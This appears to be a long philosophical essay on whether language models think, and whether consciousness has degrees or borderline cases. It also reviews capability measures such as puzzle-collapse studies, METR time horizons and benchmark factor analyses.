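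In a discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, one commenter objects that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce the right reply to every message, and nobody would call it intelligent. So how a system produces its answers matters as well as what they are. The commenter compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes.

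The look-up table is a serious objection to any definition that mentions only tasks, but a less serious one to actual models. Millière and Buckner point out that these models produce text that is not in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The fruit comparison justifies more checking, but not a "no" before the results are in.

Other commenters on the blog doubt that the question is a good one. One imagines aliens who bring their favourite pastime, staring at a rock, to Earth. People might argue about whether this is a game, since it is play but involves no strategy. The word "game" worked well enough before, but its past use doesn't settle the new case, and the commenter thinks we need new categories for machines too. Another asks whether "it" in "is it intelligent?" means one conversation, one version of a model, or everything running on the company's computers.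 The choice could affect any score, because a company can run thousands of copies at once, and their abilities together may differ from those of a single copy.

### Banning the word

Some of these disputes might disappear if the parties chose their words more carefully. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute was at least partly about the facts, and if not, it was probably about how to use the word.

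The colleagues can try this with "think", but they also have to give up "understand", "reason" and "intelligent", or they will have the same dispute about those words. The table lists claims that one of them might still make.

| Claim without "think" | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can solve scheduling puzzles unlike any in its training text. | Giving it new puzzles |
| It uses a general procedure and doesn't retrieve a stored answer. | Examining and altering its internal states |
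| It has a state that stands for each person's free hours. | Changing that state and seeing whether the schedule changes to match |
| Its owner can rely on the schedule without checking it. | Its record of errors and the cost of a mistake |
| It has no living body. | Nothing further, since both already agree |
| It feels like something to be the chatbot. | No agreed test |

If the colleagues disagree about any of the first four claims, they can investigate it, and the answer may be a matter of degree even if the word "think" is all or nothing. If they disagree only because one of them believes nothing can think without a living body, they have no fact left to look for, because they already agree about the body and differ only about what the word requires.

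Someone might object that thinking has a hidden nature, as gold does, and that banning the word hides the real question. Scientists sometimes correct a label by studying the things it applies to. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of kelp, which people called a plant until biologists found that it belongs to a different group. But people can still ask the question without the word "thinking", by asking whether a chatbot shares whatever explains how people plan their week. That is a factual question, although there may be no single explanation of how people do this.

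A dispute about a word can still be worth having. Keller and Eisenmann cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that describing language models as minds affects how people use them and how governments regulate them. Someone who wants to keep "think" for living things could argue that applying it to machines leads people to trust them too much, while someone who wants to extend it could argue that restricting it leads people to underestimate what machines can do. Both arguments are about the consequences of how we use the word, and discovering what thinking really is would not make them unnecessary.

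Chalmers allowed an exception for a few basic ideas that people may be unable to express in any other terms. A dispute about one of these ideas can be real even if neither side can restate it, and he suggests consciousness as a possible example. In his disagreement with Beckmann and Queloz, Searle could accept that the bridge pattern responds to words and pictures and guides the model's answers. He also does not have to predict any mistakes, because the man in the room makes none. If he cannot say that the symbols mean nothing to the machine, he has to find other words for what it lacks. In later work, he argued that a state can have meaning of its own only if it is conscious or could become so. Their remaining disagreement is therefore largely about consciousness and how it bears on meaning, and none of the puzzles in the first row of the table would settle it.

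## Whether consciousness has degrees or borderline cases

Some philosophers believe that nothing can think unless it has experiences. If they are right, and if everything either has experiences or has none, then "thinks" has at least one sharp boundary, even if reasoning and planning come in degrees. A machine without experiences would not think at all, however well it planned.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature (Nagel 1974). In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives the example of someone who pinches the back of her hand. The mild pain is conscious, but if she is thinking about something else, her knowledge that Obama was president in 2010 is not.

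*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this with access consciousness, which a mental state has if the system can reason with it, report it or act on it. AI systems may already have some access consciousness, since they can report on some of their internal states. Whether those states feel like anything is a separate question, so degrees of access would not show that experience has degrees.

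### Dim lights and borderline lights

Someone who says that a dog is more conscious than a snail is comparing amounts of consciousness. Someone who says that a snail is borderline conscious means that it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the snail has any experience. People often confuse these two claims, but either could be true without the other.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it glows at all. He accepts that experience can be more or less intense but denies that anything is borderline conscious. Consciousness could also have borderline cases without having degrees. Schwitzgebel suggests that cars, bicycles and buses may all be vehicles to the same extent, although a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline vehicle. Similarly, dogs and people could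 be equally conscious while a few other creatures are borderline cases.

An experience can be vague without being a borderline case of consciousness. People can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, but it definitely feels like something to picture the hen.

### Four options

Schwitzgebel argues for borderline consciousness by elimination. Anyone who asks which things are conscious has to accept one of four answers:

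- Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
- Everything is conscious (panpsychism).
- A sharp line separates conscious things from the rest.
- Some things are borderline cases.

Few people accept either of the first two, and Schwitzgebel thinks that even those who do usually face the choice between the last two. A panpsychist who says that every electron is conscious still has to say which combinations of electrons are. Unless every scattered collection of particles has its own experiences, there is a division between those that do and those that don't, and it is either sharp or vague. An eliminativist typically rejects a philosophical notion of consciousness that assumes too much, such as that consciousness is immaterial. But she will probably accept a more modest property that people have when they are in pain and that stones lack, and the same question arises about whether its boundary is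 sharp or vague.

His case against a sharp line starts from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes its information widely available, for example to memory, speech and planning. In other theories, consciousness requires flexible learning or the ability to represent one's own mental states. Availability and flexibility are matters of degree. If consciousness consists in having enough of some such feature, "enough" is probably vague, as it is when we say someone has enough hair not to be bald.

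A graded basis doesn't guarantee borderline cases, since "acute" has an exact boundary although angles vary by degree. But Schwitzgebel argues that no theory gives a reason to expect an exact boundary for consciousness. An epistemicist could answer that the boundary exists even if no one has a reason to draw it where it is. Schwitzgebel asks epistemicists to consider instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like the physics term for an electron's lowest energy state, which an electron is either in or not.

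Someone who wants a sharp line might compare the start of consciousness to water freezing, though freezing takes time and so allows brief intermediate states. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. If consciousness starts that way, many abilities should appear at once, but animals show nearly a continuum of abilities, and no such moment is evident as a fetus develops. Waking up is a sudden change in people, but it isn't the start of consciousness, because people have experiences in dreams. If consciousness can instead switch on while hardly anything else changes, it makes little difference to what a creature does.

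The other way to defend a sharp line is to say that the first step into consciousness is tiny. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning a single penny, which is hardly different from being broke but is still some money. But it is hard to find a creature with so little experience. A lizard sees a great deal, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. The same applies to ants and snails. The philosopher David Chalmers followed this reasoning down to systems as simple as a thermostat, which is close to panpsychism.

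The argument makes a sharp line seem unlikely if consciousness is a biological or functional process. It is much weaker if experience is something beyond such processes, since experience then need not appear gradually as they do.

### Nothing, nothing, something

The main objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody can imagine one. We can imagine that a snail has some faint experience, which is already an experience, or that it has none, but when we try to imagine something in between, we end up imagining one of these two. Schwitzgebel once had this difficulty himself. In his blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), he wrote that he could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, so that it was vague whether the bottle was in the backpack, but couldn't make sense of the same vagueness for experience.

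His later answer is that nobody can say what a borderline state would be like, as the objection requires, because by definition such a state isn't determinately like anything. A person who looks at a crowd through a filter that shows only the clearly bald will see nobody who is borderline bald, but only because the filter hides them. A state can also be coherent without being imaginable. Nobody can hold 3i pebbles, where i is the square root of −1, but mathematicians and physicists use such numbers without contradiction.

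This removes an argument against borderline consciousness without adding one in its favour, so the case still depends on the four options.

### Antony and Simon

Michael Antony bases an argument about concepts on the difficulty of imagining borderline cases of consciousness. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), he sets out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, anyone who understands a vague word must be able to conceive of a series from clear cases to clear non-cases in which some feature gradually changes. For "bald", the feature is the amount of hair. For "conscious", some candidates, such as having a point of view, already imply consciousness and so can't lead up to it. Others, such as having a certain brain structure, are not part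 of the concept, because people who disagree about whether consciousness is physical still share the concept.

Schwitzgebel replies that we may not fully understand our own concept of consciousness. In the year 1500, people could pick out gold and living things without knowing what made them so. They might have wrongly thought that metals shade gradually from lead into gold and that everything is either alive or not.

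Simon's argument relies on a different principle. If something is a borderline case, he says, there must be a description of it that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. "He is 5 feet 10 inches" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men, but "He is borderline tall" does not, because it asserts that he is borderline without showing why.

He then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. If zombies are conceivable, a complete description of a snail's nervous system leaves open that the snail is definitely a zombie, so it can't show that the snail is a borderline case. Simon argues that descriptions of experience can't show a borderline case either. Michael Tye gives the example of a listener who hears ever quieter tones until she isn't sure whether she heard one. Simon points out that there could still be an exact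 moment when she stopped hearing them, even if she doesn't know when it was. He concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases, because neither kind of description can establish one. He allows that the term could be indeterminate in some other way, and that concepts nobody has yet developed might make it possible to describe a borderline case.

The principle is plausible for "tall" but doubtful for consciousness. If zombies are conceivable, a physical description can't show that a creature is clearly conscious either. We know there are clear cases only because each of us is one. We couldn't know a borderline case from the inside in the same way, so even if there were some, we would expect to lack a description that reveals them. Simon has explained why borderline cases would be hard to recognise, but has not shown that there are none.

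His conclusion also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that consciousness is physical. As Simon notes, all the leading theories use vague terms, so if "phenomenally conscious" is precise, each can be at best approximately right.

### Tye's two ingredients

Tye thinks consciousness must be vague if it depends on how a brain works, but he also thinks we can't conceive of borderline cases of it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of his 2021 book of the same name, he resolves the conflict by separating two ingredients. The first, which he calls "consciousness*", is a bare feel without content. It has no borderline cases, and even the smallest particles have it. The second is representation. A creature is conscious when its particles pass consciousness* on to states that represent something and are ready to guide action.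 A rock has no such states, so it isn't conscious, although its particles are conscious*. Whether a state is ready to guide action can be vague, and on Schwitzgebel's reading this is how Tye allows for borderline conscious animals.

The reviewer objects that the original problem returns if consciousness* is sharp, because some borderline arrangements of particles then pass it on and others don't, and any line between them looks as arbitrary as the one Tye rejected. The reviewer also doubts that Tye needed consciousness* at all, since he could have identified consciousness with representations that are ready to guide action and accepted that it is vague. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they believed in a vital force that a thing either had or lacked. Biologists gave up the vital force and now accept viruses as borderline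 cases. Belief in a sharp line around consciousness could rest on a similar mistake. Tye replies that giving up the sharp notion would mean that feelings never existed, but the comparison doesn't imply this, because giving up the vital force didn't mean that nothing had ever been alive.

### What there could be more of

Andrew Lee thinks that the facts about degrees of consciousness depend on which theory of consciousness is right. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) argues that most theories imply that there are degrees, and analyzes when a quantity counts as an amount of consciousness. This analysis is needed because a quantity can accompany consciousness without measuring it. For instance, if global workspace theory is true, one could measure how many parts of a brain receive a piece of information, but a critic could say that this measures only how widely the information is broadcast.

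In another essay, Lee describes consciousness as having a subjective point of view, which a rock lacks, and says that a person's experiences at a given moment together make up what it is like to be her. Having a point of view seems to be all or nothing, though her experiences can differ from another creature's in many ways.

IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* treats an animal's perception of its surroundings as one kind of consciousness, and perception has degrees. The philosopher William Lycan thinks that phenomenal consciousness alone does not come in degrees, according to *Degrees of consciousness* (2019), a post on the blog Conscious Entities. The post suggests several things that could vary, including attention, certainty and the complexity of what a creature perceives. With several dimensions, ranking creatures raises the same problem as ranking Ana, Ben and Cara. If a hawk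 has more detailed visual experiences than a dog, and the dog has more detailed experiences of smell, we have to weigh sight against smell to say which is more conscious overall.

### "More conscious than"

Some philosophers think that such comparisons don't make sense. Peter Carruthers holds that a patient can be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but that it is definitely like something to be partly awake. On this view, "more conscious" makes sense when it means "more awake", but not when it is applied to experience itself.

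Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it makes sense to call one thing more conscious than another, because "conscious" sometimes works like "bent" or "wet". Any amount of bend or wetness is enough for the word to apply, and the amount can vary. They also discuss the objection that many comparisons using "what it's like" sound wrong. "It is more like something to be a dog than to be a snail" does sound wrong, but "there is money in her account" doesn't accept "very" or "more" in that sense either, although one account can hold more money than another.

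Whether words related to "conscious" are gradable is poor evidence about whether consciousness itself has degrees. In *Awareness by Degree*, Silva and Siscoe (2025) show that "aware that" passes the usual tests for gradable words but "knows that" fails them. For example, it is odd to say that someone "slightly knows" that smoking causes cancer. But the paper leaves phenomenal consciousness aside, since a person can be aware of a fact, such as that 6 × 4 = 24, while she is asleep and has no experience of it.

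If Lee and Mankowitz are right, the comparative "more conscious" still doesn't support the existence of borderline cases. "More conscious", like "wetter", implies that the plain adjective applies, so a snail that is more conscious than a jellyfish is conscious. Simon says he can accept this point about grammar.

### No fact of the matter

Carruthers has a sharp notion of experience but a graded theory of what underlies it. He identifies phenomenal consciousness with perceptual information that the brain broadcasts widely. He thinks this broadcasting is all or nothing in humans, because brain activity either reaches the threshold for spreading or dies away. Schwitzgebel disagrees, citing experiments in which brain activity fell between these two patterns. Carruthers finds no sharp threshold across species, because the systems that receive the information in a monkey or a salmon resemble ours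 only in some respects.

He thinks experience can't be partial, so he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether the salmon is conscious, rather than that it is partly conscious. People form the concept of experience by attending to their own states, and nothing in that practice fixes how similar another creature's states have to be to count as experience. Anyone who drew a boundary would be choosing where to put it. He adds that the lack of an answer doesn't matter, because someone who knew everything about how a salmon perceives, remembers and decides would have nothing left to learn about its mind.

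Critics answer that if salmon do feel pain, a theory on which there is no fact about whether they do has left out the most important thing. Carruthers would say that these critics are assuming an extra property that his theory denies. His view is therefore only as plausible as his theory of experience, but he doesn't have to explain what a half-experience is.

David Papineau also thinks that the word leaves some cases open, but for a different reason. He imagines a people who had a word for whale oil before the arrival of a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. If nothing in their usage settled whether the word meant the substance or anything that did its job, there was no answer to whether it applied to the new product. Similarly, our use of "conscious" may not settle whether the word refers to a state of the brain or to what that state does. This kind of openness is not a matter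 of degree, because the petroleum product isn't partway along a scale towards whale oil.

Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, observes that people expect science to discover whether octopuses are conscious, but not how few hairs make a man bald. He nevertheless thinks that different groups of scientists can legitimately stipulate what "conscious" refers to, within limits set by the evidence, as he argues biologists do with "species". Chalmers objects that how we define "conscious" cannot change whether a mouse has experiences. He is right if there is already a fact about whether it does, but Carruthers denies that there is.

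### A machine with nothing hidden

Suppose engineers publish every physical and functional fact about a machine. It has something like a global workspace, which sends information to 700 of the machine's subsystems. Suppose also that, if the workspace theory is true, sending it to 900 would clearly be enough for consciousness and sending it to 500 clearly would not.

| View | Status of the machine | What the engineers might still not know |
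|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel | borderline, if the workspace theory is true | whether the theory is true |
| Antony and Simon | definitely conscious or definitely not | which of the two |
| Tye | its particles have consciousness*, and the machine may be borderline | whether particles have consciousness* |
| Papineau | perhaps unsettled, because it does a brain's job in a different material | nothing about the machine |
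| Carruthers | no fact of the matter | nothing |

On Lee's view, the figure of 700 might also be an amount of consciousness, if reach is the relevant quantity under the correct theory. But if any amount is enough for "conscious" to apply, calling this machine more conscious than one that reaches 600 implies that it is conscious, which Schwitzgebel would leave open.

Assigning a probability to consciousness suits some rows of the table better than others. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an early attempt to estimate how likely it is that AI systems are conscious, and reports that the evidence against consciousness in language models is not decisive. If Simon is right, a credence of 0.2 expresses doubt about a definite fact. On Carruthers's view there is no such fact, though one can still be unsure whether his view is correct. In *AI and Consciousness*,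 Schwitzgebel argues that companies will have built thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed before we know whether such systems are conscious. This claim is about our ignorance, and would hold even if none of those systems were borderline cases.

If thinking requires experience, the machine can't be more clearly a thinker than it is conscious. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would then be at best a borderline thinker, even if it solved every scheduling puzzle the two colleagues gave it. If thinking doesn't require experience, the colleagues can keep examining how the machine solves the puzzles without resolving anything in the table.

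## Measuring machine thinking by degree

Suppose one of the two colleagues has to decide whether the chatbot should draw up her department's weekly rota. The chatbot would have to fit new combinations of shifts together, remember what people asked for last week, and read the notes they leave on a paper form. A human assistant who can think could probably do all three, because human abilities tend to occur together, but saying that the chatbot thinks doesn't justify the same prediction. Saying that it doesn't think is no more useful if the speaker means that it has no experiences, since it might still draw up a perfect rota.

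Imagine that the department gives two chatbots 100 examples of each task.

| | New rotas solved | Requests remembered | Notes read correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot B | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The two chatbots have the same average score, but only the separate scores show that chatbot A is clearly the better choice if someone types up the notes and keeps a list of last week's requests.

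In their official rules, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing. An editor can't tell from the statement whether a model would notice a faulty statistical test in a manuscript. Lin would ask which tasks a system performs reliably, and with which tools and settings, because the same model can do much more when it can search the web or run code.

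### From a failure to an absence

Much of the evidence that machines don't think consists of tasks they fail. The best-known recent example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

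Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero once the puzzles were large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also wrote out less of their working, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

A collapse like this can result simply from errors accumulating over many moves. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes L moves without an error with probability p^L.

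| Discs | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The solver in the third column is as accurate on each move with eight discs as with five, but its success rate drops from 73% to 8%. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason.

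*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give only the first part of a ten-disc solution, and the discs' labels were shuffled so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

Small errors can't explain every failure, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle nearly every time but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves. To fail an 11-move puzzle 99% of the time through independent errors, a solver would have to get about a third of its moves wrong. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of larger river puzzles in training. If so, it was much better at one kind of planning than at another, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it reasons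 would leave out that difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply, pointed out that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that nobody could solve. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but note that most models had already failed at three. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data.

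According to The Decoder, Lawsen had the model Claude 4 Opus write the reply as a joke and has said that it contains many mistakes. Its point about impossible puzzles is still sound, but its result about programs is only preliminary. The Decoder also describes a replication by researchers in Spain, who found the same sharp drops but disputed what Shojaee and colleagues had concluded from them.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a critical article in Communications of the ACM, argues from the puzzles that these models can't reason "reliably" about problems unlike those they trained on. This claim is weaker than the title suggests, because reliability comes in degrees and a system that reasons unreliably still reasons some of the time.

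### The same puzzles a year later

These results describe models from early 2025. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six mostly newer models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model solved the fifth. But GPT-5 Pro did better than most at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. It solved all the levels up to the sixth, while most of the others began to fail at the third. Which model reasons best therefore depends on the puzzle.

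Utsho and colleagues assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, so they take abrupt drops in accuracy as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their paper also gives the formula p^L, which produces an abrupt drop even when accuracy on each step stays the same.

Other researchers have overcome the collapse by changing how they use the models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, showed the model only what it needed for that move, and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the winning answer is right with this probability:

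p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the model has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of four gives it a 99% chance. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. A small difference in ability at each step can therefore separate near-certain failure from near-certain success. One could credit the success to the voting system instead of the model, which is a good reason to state exactly what a score measures. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether these results bear on thinking.

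Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that most steps in the checkers puzzle were easy, but models got a few wrong more than half the time, so adding votes only confirmed the mistake. The hard steps were mostly different for each model. Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having models look several moves ahead and comparing forecasts that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 checkers on each side in 80% of runs.

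The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed at about four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. The results aren't directly comparable, because Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and split up the task. Still, they show how quickly claims about what these models can't do go out of date, and companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5.2.

These experiments also suggest how to interpret a failure. A system that gets a step wrong one time in ten has the ability but sometimes makes mistakes. If it gets the step wrong all ten times, it probably lacks something that step requires, though it may have everything the other steps require.

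### Defining a concept and using it

Inferring understanding from success can also fail. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because human misunderstandings are predictable, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to detect them. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will both define and write one incorrectly. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model and a student can give the same exam answers but act very differently outside the exam.

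Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Write a new example | 40% |
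| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

The paper reports the first figure as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

A critic could say that students also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. They also tried a stricter exam, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Passing it predicted how the models did on further questions only slightly better than a correct definition did.

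The results show that a correct definition predicts less about these models than it would about a person. Most of the models' answers were right, though, so this doesn't show that they had no grasp of the concepts.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are poor evidence about a model released in late 2026. Models already differed in 2025. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge their own examples, GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, tying for the worst result, so a model can be consistent and still misapply concepts it has defined.

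### Ten abilities, or hours of work

Some researchers measure how much a machine can do instead of asking whether it thinks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI models with a well-educated adult. It scores them on ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

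The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. That zero matters to someone who wants an assistant that learns the job over several months, but not to someone who wants help with a proof. The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted, as it did for the three politicians, and GPT-5's would be zero if memory were treated as essential.

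METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a familiar unit. It times skilled people on many tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A simple curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the time horizon. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then complete 90% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. METR estimates how steep the curve is from the data, so the real percentages will differ, but the success rate still falls gradually, with no sudden drop at 27 hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

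In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Researchers can use a series of scores like this to make forecasts that later results can test. The binary claim that a model thinks could not have been used to predict the next doubling, because it became no more or less true with each one.

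A time horizon is still a poor guide to tasks unlike the ones in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, and that the people timed on them have on average about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. Real work also depends on earlier conversations and unwritten habits. The colleague's rota might take a person two hours, but if much of the job is knowing who refuses to work with whom, a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model could do it.

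Tasks that call for judgement are another exception. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The time a task takes a person therefore doesn't fully determine how hard it is for a model.

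### Is one scale enough?

If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number can replace a long list of scores with little loss of information. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, found a large first component that rose with scores on nearly all the tests. The second component distinguished models that were good at using tools to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

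The first component is good evidence that a single scale is useful, but weaker evidence that models have a single underlying ability. Scores would rise together if skills carried over from one area to another, but also if companies simply worked on every test at once, and Burnham asks which is happening. In earlier work, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

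The strength of the main component also depends on which models researchers include. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. A single "growth" score would predict both quite well, but it would be nearly useless for guessing which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. Likewise, a sample that runs from early models to recent ones will show a strong main component because the recent ones are better at almost everything. That component may be of little use to someone choosing between two models released in the same month, who needs to know how those two differ.

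Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly tie on Epoch's index, a single score that combines many tests. Epoch also gave six models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, though a buyer who relied on the index would have expected them to do about equally well. Fable's lead on one organisation's tasks doesn't make it better in general. The order might be reversed on another employer's tasks, and a single score can't show this kind of variation.

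Abilities can also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated where answers are harder to check.

One scale works well for comparing models from different years and tracking overall progress. It works less well for choosing between models of the same generation or predicting how a model will do on a task unlike those in the score. A profile is worth the extra work in those cases.

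### Where scores mislead

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them stories about someone who hasn't seen what the child has. Keller and Eisenmann describe one in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs will say that someone who has only read the label expects chocolate. GPT-4 solved about as many such tasks as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person in the story could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". A test that is valid for children may therefore measure something else in a model, such as familiarity with the story.

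The changed story doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 was unable to represent beliefs, either. When other researchers spelled out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, many of the models' errors disappeared. Some of the models had lacked this fact, which children learn by looking at such bags.

A score also stops being informative once most models are close to the maximum. Keller and Eisenmann recount that models soon approached 100% on SQuAD and GLUE, two tests of language understanding, and then on the harder tests that replaced them. Two models that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder tasks. Writing harder tests is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

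Even a good test may only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score usually means a better model but doesn't show how much better. Suppose three successive models score 60, 70 and 80, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores and dividing by 100 keeps their order, as squaring did with degrees of truth, but the scores become 36, 49 and 64, and progress seems to be speeding up. An hour of human work is a meaningful unit, but it measures the tasks, and nobody has shown that a model with twice the time horizon thinks twice as much.

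A high score also doesn't prove that a system thinks, if thinking requires more than performance. Shojaee and colleagues cite Searle's Chinese room to explain why they didn't let models solve the puzzles with programs, since a system can use a tool without understanding the problem. But Searle's argument also applies to a model that writes out all 1,023 moves by itself, so even a perfect score would not settle his dispute with people who think that understanding means having the right abilities. The colleague with the rota can test the chatbot on last month's shifts and count the mistakes without taking a side.
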